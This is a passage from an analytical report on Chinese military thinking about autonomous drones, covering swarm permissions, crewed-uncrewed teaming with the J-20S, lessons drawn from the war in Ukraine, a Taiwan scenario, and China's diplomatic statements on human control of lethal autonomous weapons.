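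| Time limit | When to attack within the limit | Holds |
| Recall | Nothing | Fails for the drones out of contact |

The area is only as exact as the drones' navigation. If a drone that steers by terrain matching is 500 metres off, it may register a village 300 metres outside the area as inside it. Operators can leave a margin at the edges, but this reduces the area searched.

How much the software has to interpret depends on the type of target it is given. It has little to interpret if the target is "radars that are switched on", and more if it is "command vehicles", since an ordinary lorry with an extra aerial can look like one. If the target is "all enemies", almost all of the interpretation is left to the software.

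The time limit reduces the risk from changes that the swarm can't detect. If friendly infantry reach the box half an hour early, a swarm with a 10-minute permission is much less dangerous to them than one with a 40-minute permission. If the operator sets no limit, the permission lasts until the batteries run out, and a swarm with an hour's endurance may be 100 kilometres away by then.

Recall is the only one of the four that lets a person react to something new, and it needs a working link. A designer could make each drone hold its fire unless it has heard from the operator in the last five minutes. An enemy could then disarm the swarm with a jammer, just as cutting the cable disabled the garrison's automatic defences in the earlier example. A compromise is to allow fewer kinds of target when contact breaks, so that a drone may still attack a transmitting radar but not vehicles. That would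 keep much of the swarm's value against air defences. Chinese engineers already study what information a drone should keep after it loses contact, and this rule would only add which targets it may no longer attack.

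## How are crewed and uncrewed systems meant to fight together?

In crewed-uncrewed teaming (有人/无人协同), people direct drones or robots from an aircraft, vehicle or squad that is in the same fight. In the usual Chinese version, the crew of a stealth fighter stays back and sends a few drones ahead to scout, jam, act as decoys or strike. The crew normally chooses the targets, so they are more directly involved in each attack than the operator of a large swarm. But Chinese descriptions are often vague about who approves a drone's attack. Teaming also depends on a radio link that the enemy will try to break.

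CSBA's Noon and Bassler found that Chinese theorists treat teaming and swarms as two separate ways to use drones in air combat. In teaming, crewed "mothership" fighters direct autonomous drones during the battle, while swarms are meant to overwhelm the enemy with numbers. CNA's *the race for sixth generation fighter supremacy* (2025), which draws partly on Chinese writings, concludes that both China and the United States expect drones to support crewed fighters for the foreseeable future.

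That conclusion concerns who sits in the aircraft, not who decides to fire. Three officers at the Air Force Command College, Bao Zhenfeng, Li Geng and Qu Min, predicted in *PLA Daily* in April 2023 that drones would move from a supporting role in air battles to a central one, according to a NIDS chapter by Aita Moriki.

### The second seat

A fighter pilot already has to fly, watch the radar, avoid air defences and fight. A Chinese team that simulated J-20 stealth fighters against American F-22s said that relying on one pilot to control drones in combat was a significant obstacle to crewed-uncrewed teaming, according to EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 ‘Defeats’ U.S. F-22 Raptor In Simulated Fight Between Stealth Fighters*. The two-seat J-20S gives drone control to a second crew member.

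AVIC, the state company that makes the two-seat J-20S fighter, showed a half-size model of it at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. AVIC said the aircraft could have a role in tactical command and control, according to Kadidal's *Two-seat J-20 emerges as potential combat C2 aircraft*. The commentator Wang Mingliang described that role on China Central Television (CCTV) on 1 November 2026, as Global Times reported in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (2026). He said the pilot in front flies and fights, while the person behind manages drone formations, plans missions against land and sea targets, and assigns targets.

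Lianhe Zaobao's *官媒披露歼-20十年迭代细节 双座型或承担空中作战指挥功能*, a Singaporean report on the same broadcast, says that Wang called this person a "system controller" (系统控制员) who gives other aircraft combat tasks and target indications (目标指示), which tell them where to find something to attack. The pilot of another crewed fighter can still look at the target, doubt it and hold fire. A drone has nobody on board to do that, so sending the indication may be the last human decision before the attack.

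Claims that the J-20S's second seat is for controlling drones became firmer as they spread. AVIC said "could", and Lianhe Zaobao's headline says "may" (或). Eight days after the broadcast, El Español's *China dedica el segundo asiento de su caza biplaza J-20S* (2026) reported that Beijing had decided to give the seat to a drone swarm operator. The aircraft has flown in public, but the evidence that its crews control drones in service consists mostly of statements by its maker, officials and commentators.

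Directing drones from the back seat would also require a great deal of automation. In *有人/无人机智能协同: 机遇与挑战* (2024), a review of crewed-uncrewed cooperation, Lü Jinhu, Ran Maopeng and colleagues wrote that people mainly control drones from ground stations and that some drones still need two or more operators. If one person directs three such drones, each gets at most a sixth of the human attention it had before, and software has to do the work the operators no longer can.

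### Who detects, who chooses and who fires

In the clearest division of labour, drones find the targets and crewed aircraft flying behind them shoot the targets down. Jiang Yan and Liu Zhengyuan proposed this in *PLA Daily* in May 2023. The Chinese navy had already tried something similar. According to Aita's NIDS chapter, CCTV showed a naval fighter unit in July 2022 during a live-fire exercise in which drones flew through dangerous airspace and tried to send firing data to fighters far behind them. Aita does not report how well the data guided the missiles.

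In other tasks the drone carries the weapon. According to the South China Morning Post's *Drones to become ‘loyal wingmen’ for China’s advanced J-20 stealth fighter jets*, the commentator Wei Dongxu told CCTV that the back-seat pilot would order the "loyal wingmen" (drones that escort a crewed aircraft) to attack while the other pilot flies. El Español says drones map hostile radars, jam communications, lure air-defence missiles, or drop their own weapons on coordinates that the fighter assigns.

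The table combines these accounts. The last column and the entries for jamming and decoys are partly inference. The bottom row describes drones that two Chinese writers forecast in 2019.

| Task | Who detects | Who picks the target | Who fires | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting for the fighter's missiles | Drone | Crew | Crew | The crew loses the drone's data and may be unable to shoot |
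| Jamming | Drone | Crew sets the area, software follows the signals | Nobody | The drone can go on jamming, perhaps against friendly radios |
| Decoy | Other drones note which radars react | Crew chooses the route | Only the enemy | The drone flies the rest of its route |
| Strike on assigned coordinates | Drone or another sensor | Crew | Drone, on the crew's order | The drone attacks the old coordinates or turns back, depending on its program |
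| Strike by a drone that identifies targets itself | Drone | Drone | Drone | The attack goes ahead |

A single attack can use several rows of the table. Suppose a J-20S has three drones about 100 kilometres ahead of it. Drone A flies on as a decoy, and an air-defence battery switches on its radar to track it. Drone B locates the radar in 5 seconds and reports it. The operator takes 15 seconds to look at the radar's position and type, check for anything civilian nearby, and assign the target to drone C. Drone C flies 20 kilometres at 250 metres a second, which takes 80 seconds.

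In this invented case, the whole attack lasts 100 seconds, and the human decision takes 15 of them. The operator could save those 15 seconds by sending drone C towards the radar at once and confirming the attack while it is on its way. The argument from speed is therefore weak here, though it would be stronger if C were already beside the radar when the radar came on.

Chinese researchers have not settled these roles either. In *Operational Paradigm and Intelligent Decision-Making Architecture for Manned–Unmanned Cooperative Air Combat* (July 2026), Lü Maolong, Ding Chenbo and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically analysed how such teams operate in typical air fights, and that the technical research was fragmented. The team includes researchers from the Air Force Engineering University and a PLA unit, so the criticism comes from people close to the eventual users.

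### Servants and partners

Iida's study describes a July 2019 *PLA Daily* article in which Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao wrote that uncrewed forces would become the main actors in war, usually working with crewed forces but sometimes carrying out missions alone. They expected people and machines to change from master and servant to partners who complement each other.

Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming described what such a partner might do in the same newspaper that December. Their future uncrewed systems would search for targets, analyse what they find, tell friend from foe and attack, all autonomously. Zhou and Gao called this human-machine joint operations, although the machine would carry out every step of the attack after people decided to send it.

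"Partner" is too generous a word for that arrangement, because a human wingman can question or refuse an order, which a drone that picks its own targets would not do. Such a drone would also widen the gap in responsibility that Wu and Qiao described, since the crew would have to answer for an attack on a target it never saw.

### When the link fails

The mothership's closeness to the drone partly protects the link from jamming. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a fighter 100 kilometres away reaches the drone 25 times more strongly than one from a station 500 kilometres away with the same power and similar antennas, and a jammer needs more power to drown it out. Drones can also relay signals for one another. A 2019 commentary in *China National Defense Daily*, which Iida summarizes, proposed keeping communications drones at high altitude for long periods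 to secure the links in a naval battle.

A stealth fighter's crew may want to cut the link to their drones. Lü Jinhu and colleagues point out that a crewed aircraft must stay radio-silent to get through enemy defences without being detected early. But the operator in the back seat has to transmit to direct the drones, and each transmission could help the enemy find the aircraft. Engineers can narrow the beam to make it harder to intercept, though the antenna must then point at each drone. Crews may well stop transmitting at the most dangerous moment, when the drones are nearest to their targets.

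The drones' next actions depend on instructions written before take-off. In the example, suppose the link fails just after the operator has assigned the radar to drone C. The order still stands, but the battery may switch off its radar and drive away. If C attacks the old coordinates, it might hit an empty field or people who have stopped there since. If C searches for the battery again and attacks whatever looks like it, software is choosing the target instead of the operator. The cautious instruction is to turn back, but then jamming alone defeats the attack, as it would for a swarm that may not fire without contact.

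A compromise would let C attack only if its sensors still detect the same radar in the same place. The operator's decision would then still largely apply, because the only relevant change might be in who is nearby. As with swarms, this works better for transmitting radars than for command vehicles.

### The September 2025 parade

*The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025) describes a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 in which the PLA showed both the crewed and uncrewed parts of such a team. Trucks towed a new stealth drone past Xi Jinping. It resembled the FH-97 series, made by the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, but had a single air intake on top. The GJ-11, a larger stealth attack drone, also appeared. In the fly-past that followed, a J-20S led a formation of J-20s.

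Two weeks earlier Major General Wu Zeke of the CMC's Joint Staff Department had said that all the equipment on display would be in active service. Aita infers that, if this statement is taken at face value, the new drone was probably entering mass production, and he suggests that China might deploy such aircraft before the United States. He notes that the comparable American drone, the YFQ-42, had made its first flight only on 27 August. The American drone had already flown, however, and displaying the Chinese one on a truck did not show the public that it could take off.

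There is other evidence that the forces are adopting these machines. Janes, the defence publisher, wrote that China appeared to be confirming their adoption by specialized air force and navy units. CSET researchers who read thousands of PLA procurement requests wrote in *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that state media might oversell the systems but that the PLA was delivering. They also warned that using autonomous drones well on a contested battlefield is much harder than developing them, partly because forces must avoid destroying their own drones.

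A parade cannot show how much the drones decide for themselves, including whether the GJ-11 finds its own targets or waits for coordinates, what it does without a link, and whether it needs human approval to release a weapon. According to Asia Times, state media claimed that the GJ-11 could coordinate autonomously over a digital network, but the analyst Song Zhongping cautioned that the technology was still in a training phase. Aita's closing prediction that it is only a matter of time before AI drones make strike decisions may come true, but the parade in Beijing could not have shown him that.

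### Robot wolves

In 2026 CCTV showed a ground version of teaming with packs of four-legged robots it calls "wolves". According to HK01, the packs divide the work among three types of robot. "Shadow" (暗影) scouts, "Bloody Battle" (浴血) attacks, and "Polar" (极地) carries supplies and gives other support. The robots share what they find in real time, and soldiers can direct them by voice and gesture. In one drill they worked for the first time with flying guns, drones with a built-in firearm. A drone locked on to the enemy from the air, and the wolves cleared the ground.

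Soldiers who control machines by voice and gesture have an advantage because they can see the target themselves, while a fighter crew 100 kilometres behind its drones depends largely on the drones' sensors. If the software labels a farmer as a gunman, a soldier who can see the farmer has a chance to notice the mistake.

But a gesture conveys little more than where and when to attack. If a squad leader points at a two-storey house and signals an attack, the signal doesn't establish whether a man on the stairs is a soldier, a wounded soldier or the owner of the house, and the squad leader is still outside when the robot reaches him. Gestures also stop working when the robot turns a corner, and shouted orders stop working when the shooting starts. Armies want robots to enter buildings first because soldiers can't see what is inside, so the squad leader can't see inside when the hardest decisions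 arise. An operator watching the robot's camera could take over, if the link reaches through the walls.

HK01's report does not say who, if anyone, confirmed the targets in the drill. It is similarly unclear about the VU-T10, an uncrewed armoured vehicle with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles. The vehicle reportedly navigates and identifies enemies by itself under heavy jamming, but HK01 does not say who fires. The only unit the report names, a brigade of the 83rd Group Army, had received all-terrain electric scooters among its new equipment, so the scooters are better documented as army equipment than the wolves.

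### How many drones can one crew direct?

Teaming keeps a person closer to the decision to fire than a one-operator swarm does while the drones are few, the link holds and the crew has time to look. A rough calculation shows how quickly that can change. Suppose the operator in a J-20S spends 35 seconds of every minute on the aircraft's own sensors, its radios and the needs of other aircraft. That leaves 25 seconds for the drones. If each drone needs 8 seconds a minute, the operator can handle three of them. (These figures are invented, but a simulation that EurAsian Times describes also gave the J-20 two or three drones, which scouted and drew fire while the crewed fighter struck the decisive blow.)

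Better software might cut the time an operator spends on each drone to 2 seconds, and the same operator could then direct twelve. Two seconds is enough to see that a drone is flying and has fuel, but not to judge whether a vehicle in its camera is a missile launcher. The team would then be a small swarm with a person on the loop at best. Aita thinks China puts rapid growth in numbers ahead of quality, which would push crews toward this arrangement.

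The operator's workload can also be greater than the number of drones suggests. Aita reports a Chinese concept in which an FH-97 carries several small loitering munitions in its weapons bay. Three drones with six munitions each would give the crew 18 weapons that might each need a target. Approving the targets one at a time, at 10 seconds each, would take three minutes of undivided attention, or more than seven minutes if the operator could spare only 25 seconds of each minute.

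When an enemy missile approaches the fighter, the operator's 25 seconds drop to zero, because both people on board are trying to survive. A swarm operator in a command vehicle far from the front is less likely to face that. The crew nearer the fight can therefore lose touch with its drones just when they are finding the most targets.

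## What have Chinese analysts concluded about autonomy from the war in Ukraine?

Chinese military authors mostly conclude from the war in Ukraine that drones must depend less on their operators, because jamming cuts the link between them. They also report fibre-optic control, specialised drone units and crews that move after each launch, all of which keep people flying the drones. Few authors weigh these responses against one another. The prediction that people will do less was published before Russia's invasion in February 2022, so the war can't be its source.

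### The view from Nagorno-Karabakh

Before 2022, Chinese analysts often cited the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan defeated Armenia. In a July essay in *PLA Daily*, *矛与盾的角力与争锋* ("The contest of spear and shield"), Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong (2021) described it as a duel between drones and defences against drones. Azerbaijan attacked air defences and ground troops with scouting, armed and suicide drones, and Armenia answered with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles.

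Yang and Gao judged that uncrewed combat was still at a fairly low stage. They expected people to do much less in the loop as it became more intelligent, although crewed-uncrewed teaming would remain the most effective way to fight for a long time. As an example of where weapons were heading, they cited the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 with what they called an intelligent machine gun. The New York Times reported that a distant sniper had fired the gun over a satellite link, while software corrected for the delay. If so, the killing is a better example of remote control than of autonomy.

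Their essay lists jamming as one of the defender's tools, next to lasers and microwaves. They based their case for autonomy on technical progress and rivalry, not on jamming, and argued that the side that falls behind in intelligent warfare loses. By 2026 *PLA Daily* contributors were making much the same forecast, but they relied heavily on the argument that communications links break.

### Jamming and the broken link

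The typical small attack drone in Ukraine is an FPV ("first-person view") drone. The pilot sees through its camera and steers it by radio into a target. Jamming the video or steering signal makes the drone crash or miss.

Tu, Song and Yang start from this weakness in their July 2026 article on drones with a "smart brain". They write that onboard software has to keep the drone on course without satellites, recognise targets despite interference and choose a response. They cite reports of a Russian test in which drones crossed a heavily jammed zone, switched to their cameras, matched the ground against stored maps and found targets under camouflage nets. The software then compared infrared and radar signatures before the drones attacked, which they say lowers the risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops. But little of their evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. They also acknowledge that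 reliability remains a core weakness and that opponents are improving their methods of deception.

A *PLA Daily* article of 25 March 2026 said that jamming limited drones in Ukraine and warned against relying on satellites to pilot them, according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. The *PLA Daily* article predicted that AI would overcome both problems and let drones fight as swarms.

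That conclusion is missing some steps. An army can get a drone through jamming in at least four ways, which differ widely in how much the drone does on its own.

| Method | How it copes with jamming | Weak point | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Control and video travel through the cable, not by radio | The cable can snag, and it limits the range | Everything until impact |
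| Satellite link | The signal avoids jammed ground radio | Steep dives can break it, and the provider can withdraw it | Everything while the link lasts |
| Terminal guidance | Software follows a target that the operator marked | The scene can change after the operator marks the target | Which target to attack |
| Independent search | The drone needs no link | The software may choose wrongly | The area and the type of target |

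Only independent search takes the choice of target away from people.

Russia has invested heavily in drones controlled by fibre-optic cable. At most 20 per cent of its FPV drones used fibre in July 2025, but early in 2026 the share reached 60 per cent on parts of the front, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. The cables usually reach about 20 kilometres, though a Ukrainian minister said in November 2025 that Russia had extended this to 50. DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) notes that the cables can snag and become visible.

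Chinese observers know fibre-guided drones well, partly because China has over 60 per cent of the world's capacity to make the fibre. *Autonomous Battlefield* (Cheung and McReynolds, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study of Chinese writing on the war, found that analysts followed these drones closely, including one that destroyed an American-made Abrams tank in Russia's Kursk region. Chinese strategists recommended fibre guidance as protection against jamming, and UDN reports that the PLA began testing such drones in 2025. Fibre is close to ideal for keeping a person in control, because the pilot can still turn the drone away in the last second.

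Zhang Xiaoxue and Chen Zhihua (2026) open *人工智能赋能无人侦察机发展* ("AI empowers the development of reconnaissance drones"), published in *PLA Daily* on 7 October, with an example they credit to foreign media, in which a Russian Geran-4 drone located aircraft on a Ukrainian airfield and guided fire onto them within tens of seconds. They want reconnaissance drones to plan routes, classify targets and rate threats without real-time remote control. They also want fast encrypted satellite links so that headquarters can follow the whole battlefield. These aims are compatible, since a drone that flies itself can still send pictures to an officer who decides what to attack.

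### Finishing an attack alone

The war's best evidence on autonomy concerns terminal guidance. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese report, describes an attack near the village of Borysivka, where a scouting drone had seen signs of a Russian drone crew among abandoned warehouses. Jamming defeated the first two attacks, which used ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa then flew a semi-autonomous drone, the Bumblebee. After his navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera picture with a digital map, Lipa switched control to the software. The Bumblebee lost contact with both men near the ground but still hit the outer wall.

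Lipa was in the loop for the choice of target but out of it for the last moments. A drone that loses its link a kilometre from the target and flies at 25 metres a second is without human control for 40 seconds, long enough for somebody to walk into the building. But armies have long accepted a similar loss of control with anti-tank missiles that home in by themselves after a soldier fires them.

Searching for targets independently is a much larger step, and so far the claims for it come mostly from official sources. In August 2026 the Russian state agency Sputnik published, in Chinese, a statement by the deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov that Russian forces were increasingly using FPV drones whose AI modules find and strike targets by themselves. The statement included no figures on how many drones do this or how often they choose correctly.

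In *乌军无人作战经验加速向多国扩散* ("Ukraine's experience of uncrewed combat spreads faster to other countries"; 2026), Wang Dongyang of the Academy of Military Sciences reports that Ukraine's drones already use fibre control and intelligent terminal guidance at the front. He describes swarms that coordinate by themselves as the next goal.

### Cheap drones in mass

Ukraine and Russia both use small, cheap drones in enormous numbers and expect to lose most of them. In explaining how Ukraine does this, Wang writes mostly about organisation. Ukraine created a separate uncrewed branch in June 2024 and also put drone units into its battalions and brigades. Scouting drones find a target, attack drones follow, and relay drones extend the range. He writes that Ukraine's defence ministry added 413 types of uncrewed system in the first half of 2026.

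Each piloted drone needs someone to fly it, so using more drones first requires more operators. To use invented figures, if an army wants 3,000 FPV attacks a day and each crew of a pilot and a navigator can make 12, it needs 250 crews, or 500 people on duty, before allowing for rest and losses. Software that takes over part of the flying would reduce that number, which appeals to Ukraine because its army is smaller than Russia's. The PLA, with about two million people in uniform, has less need to cut pilot numbers.

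Wang also describes an American-led exercise, Combined Resolve 26-07, in which a Ukrainian drone unit fought US troops. Drones caused about 70 per cent of an American armoured brigade's losses at the beginning, and under 30 per cent after the Americans changed how they operated. These are shares of losses, so they don't show how many vehicles the drones hit, but they suggest that troops can adapt to drones fairly quickly. Wang does not discuss this possibility.

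Outside researchers disagree about how seriously Chinese military writers take cheap drones. ISW thinks at least some in the PLA downplay them. A *PLA Daily* commentary of 12 March 2026 on Rubikon, Russia's centre for advanced uncrewed technology, praised its battlefield successes but left out its use of cheap, expendable drones. Cheung and McReynolds, however, count the FPV drone among the most significant tactical developments that Chinese analysts identified. The difference probably comes from their samples. Cheung and McReynolds collected articles about the war itself, whereas ISW also looked at equipment and at plans for landings, where authors want large, survivable machines. ISW says its selection is not a comprehensive review, and Wang's article, published five months later, gives small drones plenty of attention.

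According to Cheung and McReynolds, Chinese experts think massed attacks with the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 have validated swarm tactics in combat, but ISW reports that both armies have only experimented with swarms and that small FPV drones still dominate. Both statements can be true, because "swarm" means something different in each. A Shahed normally flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so a hundred of them can exhaust an air defence without communicating with each other. These attacks show that large numbers of drones can be effective, but they give no evidence that drones can divide up targets among themselves, as Chinese algorithms for swarms without communication links are supposed to let them do.

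The most striking claim about jamming-proof swarms has a weak source. Cheung and McReynolds repeat reports that the large Chinese drone Jiutian released 200 micro-drones in tests in Syria, and that they kept 95 per cent of their formation under heavy interference. They cite Baijiahao, a platform where account holders publish their own articles. Even if the figure is right, holding formation does not show that the drones can find or attack targets.

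### Operators as targets

Drone crews are among the first people each side tries to kill. In response, small Ukrainian teams launch their drones and move quickly before the enemy can strike back, which Wang lists as one of Ukraine's mature tactics. Fibre-optic control also helps protect crews, because a drone that sends no radio signals doesn't lead the enemy to its pilot.

Ukraine has also moved some pilots far from the front. They can fly drones over satellite links from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. But soldiers near the front still have to carry the drone to its launch site, assemble it and attach the explosives. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said it is not yet possible to protect everyone involved by keeping them away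 from the fighting.

The danger to operators is therefore mainly a reason for longer links, better shelter and more trained crews to replace losses. Autonomy adds some protection, since a pilot who can hand over control to software can leave sooner, but it does not protect the soldier who attaches the warhead.

### The raid on the airfields

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones that its agents had reportedly trucked close to the bases. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that the attack destroyed or damaged as many as 41 aircraft and supposedly took a year and a half to plan. According to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, Ukraine said some drones lost their signal and then used AI to follow their planned route, and their warheads were set to go off automatically when they detected the target.

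The raid is about as good an example as a Chinese advocate of autonomy could find, but people had decided much of it beforehand. They chose the bases, the routes and the kind of target, and a bomber parked on an airfield is easy to recognise and does not move.

Chinese reactions to the raid are hard to trace. The June 2025 issue of *PLA Watch*, by Morris and colleagues, covers Chinese military writing from that month but doesn't mention the raid. Its main item on drones is the call for a theory of uncrewed operations by Li Jian and two co-authors, who argued that the problem had shifted from building drones to knowing how to use them. Morris and colleagues add that PLA-affiliated analysts have studied Ukraine, the Caucasus and Gaza for tactics such as saturation attacks and decoys, while the PLA's own use of drones remains largely tactical.

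### How much would carry over to Taiwan?

People fly most of the drones in Ukraine, and those drones cause most of the casualties, according to VTC News. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and human oversight critical in decisions to attack. The war therefore supports only the limited claim that software helps a drone on the last stretch of its flight, not that machines can choose targets well.

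China's most likely large war, over Taiwan, would also differ from the war in Ukraine. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) finds that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms to assault or blockade Taiwan, and that Chinese authors take lessons from both sides in Ukraine.

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, well beyond the reach of a fibre cable from the mainland. Ordinary radio has a similar problem, because drones' control signals travel in nearly straight lines and the earth curves. The greatest distance at which an antenna can reach a drone is roughly

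distance in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √drone height), with heights in metres

For an antenna on a 100-metre hill and a drone at 50 metres, that makes 4.12 × (10 + 7.1), or about 70 kilometres. The drone loses contact a little over halfway across, even without jamming. Flying higher would restore the link but expose the drone to enemy radar. So for attacks launched from the mainland, the case for autonomy is stronger than in Ukraine, unless relay drones or satellites carry the signal.

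Distance also makes autonomy more dangerous. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian report, warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He expected operators to remain involved for at least the medium term. A drone crossing the strait would encounter merchant ships and fishing boats, then cities, all of which have little in common with the vehicles and trenches of eastern Ukraine. Tu, Song and Yang concede that algorithms cope badly with a completely unfamiliar battlefield.

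On Taiwan's beaches, the distances would be as short as those in Ukraine, and piloted drones would work again. But every pilot would need a place on a landing ship, so the PLA's large numbers would help less than they do on land. This may be the best reason for Chinese planners to want each operator to control many drones, and it comes from Taiwan's geography rather than the fighting in Ukraine.

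The defenders would have the easier job in a landing on Taiwan. A glossary printed with Wang's article defines the "death zone" (死亡地带) as the strip that drones keep under constant attack, usually reaching more than ten kilometres in front of the defender's line. A landing craft moving at 20 kilometres an hour needs 45 minutes to cross 15 kilometres of it. Taiwanese pilots ashore could use fibre-controlled drones much as Russian pilots did in Kursk, and the PLA would have to jam the drones or shoot them down.

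Cheung and Au (2025) report in *PLA Insights from Ukraine's Asymmetric USV Operations* that Chinese analysts admire Ukraine's uncrewed boats for being cheap, stealthy and easy to mass-produce, and see them as a way to gain an advantage at sea. But Ukraine used them against a stronger navy, and off Taiwan China would have the stronger navy, as Russia did.

### Lessons that confirm the plan

Several outside researchers suspect that the PLA sees the war in Ukraine as confirming what it already believed. ISW thinks the PLA's earlier investment in swarms and large drones skews its conclusions. Wuthnow argues in *Rightsizing Chinese Military Lessons from Ukraine* that many of the supposed lessons confirm strategies the PLA had considered for years. A NIDS chapter that cites him reaches the same conclusion. This tendency seems to extend beyond Ukraine, since PLA scholars also read the Iran war as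 proof that China is on the right track, according to Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026).

Chinese analysts' claims that the war confirms their earlier ideas do not prove bias, because some of those ideas were right. Yang and Gao thought in 2021 that drones would force defenders to spend far more than attackers, and this has often happened in Ukraine. The analysts' treatment of swarms is more suspicious. If swarms had dominated the war, Chinese analysts would have said it vindicated their plans. Swarms hardly appeared, and writers in *PLA Daily* in March 2026 called them the next stage. It is hard to think of a result that they would have taken as evidence against the plans. They may still be right, as ISW allows, since the technology could mature after this war.

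ISW partly blames the PLA's political climate, in which officers risk their careers by departing from the leadership's priorities. That would explain why an essayist who has studied jamming finds it safer to recommend AI, which Xi has asked for, than 10,000 more pilots. But authors do disagree in print. Cheung and McReynolds describe a dispute between experts who want AI at the core of future operations and others who regard it as a supplementary tool. The only evidence for the second camp, though, is one state-media report, mainly about defence against drones, where it is natural to use a program to spot incoming aircraft for a human gunner.

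The PLA's training and organization may reveal more than the essays do. If the PLA had taken cheap drones seriously, ISW would expect it to train FPV pilots on a large scale and create FPV companies in its combined-arms brigades. There are small signs of movement in that direction. Army Recognition's *China's Army Adopts Advanced FPV Drone Tactics* describes a broadcast in which soldiers trained with FPV drones, including one armed with a hand grenade.

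## Does the military writing match China's diplomatic commitments to human control?

Chinese military writing mostly fits China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons, because the ban would cover only weapons with a combination of characteristics that hardly any army wants. It fits less well with China's position that people must be able to suspend a legal autonomous weapon at any time, because some officers and engineers want drones that keep attacking when operators can't communicate with them.

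### What China has told other governments

China made most of its commitments to human control in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict particular weapons, and one bans blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the treaty. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

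China's position in these talks has shifted. In December 2016 it backed a binding protocol modelled on the laser ban, according to Kania (2018) in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Its April 2018 paper left out that support and listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation said it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, recorded that China's support covered use but not development or production. A state could therefore have built and stockpiled such weapons under the ban China wanted.

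China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, possibly through a legal instrument like the protocol on blinding laser weapons, and regulate "acceptable" ones, with each country choosing its own measures. In October 2025 China told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). It wanted states to first agree on how to define the weapons and which ones the rules would cover. A further *Working paper*, dated 27 November 2025, repeated China's general support for the law of war and added no new criteria.

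China has also endorsed human control outside the CCW. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point. In May 2026 Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, said that final authority over weapon systems must stay in human hands. Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control* reports that he also opposed developing such weapons, which went further than China's CCW delegation had in 2018.

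| Date | Commitment or statement | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | China ratifies Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons | Binding treaty |
| April 2018 | Five characteristics, then support for a ban on use | Negotiating position |
| August 2022 | Ban "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones | Negotiating position |
| November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement by two leaders |
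| October 2025 | Support for a treaty "when the conditions are mature" | Statement to a UN committee |
| November 2025 | White paper on arms control | Government policy, no legal force |
| 11 March 2026 | Defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticizes the United States for giving algorithms power over life and death | Press statement |
| May 2026 | Final authority over weapons stays with people | Conference remarks |

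Only the treaty in the first row binds China in law, and its authors wrote it in the 1970s without autonomous weapons in mind.

The newest understanding is the least formal. Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's account, quoted by Rediff, reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", and does not mention military decisions. Even Bessent's version leaves room for a good deal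 of autonomy, since a ship's defences firing at one missile would probably not count as a "major" military action.

### What the CCW decided in November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript (2026). The CCW's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA (not the American research organization) called this a softened agreement in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more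 talks* (2026).

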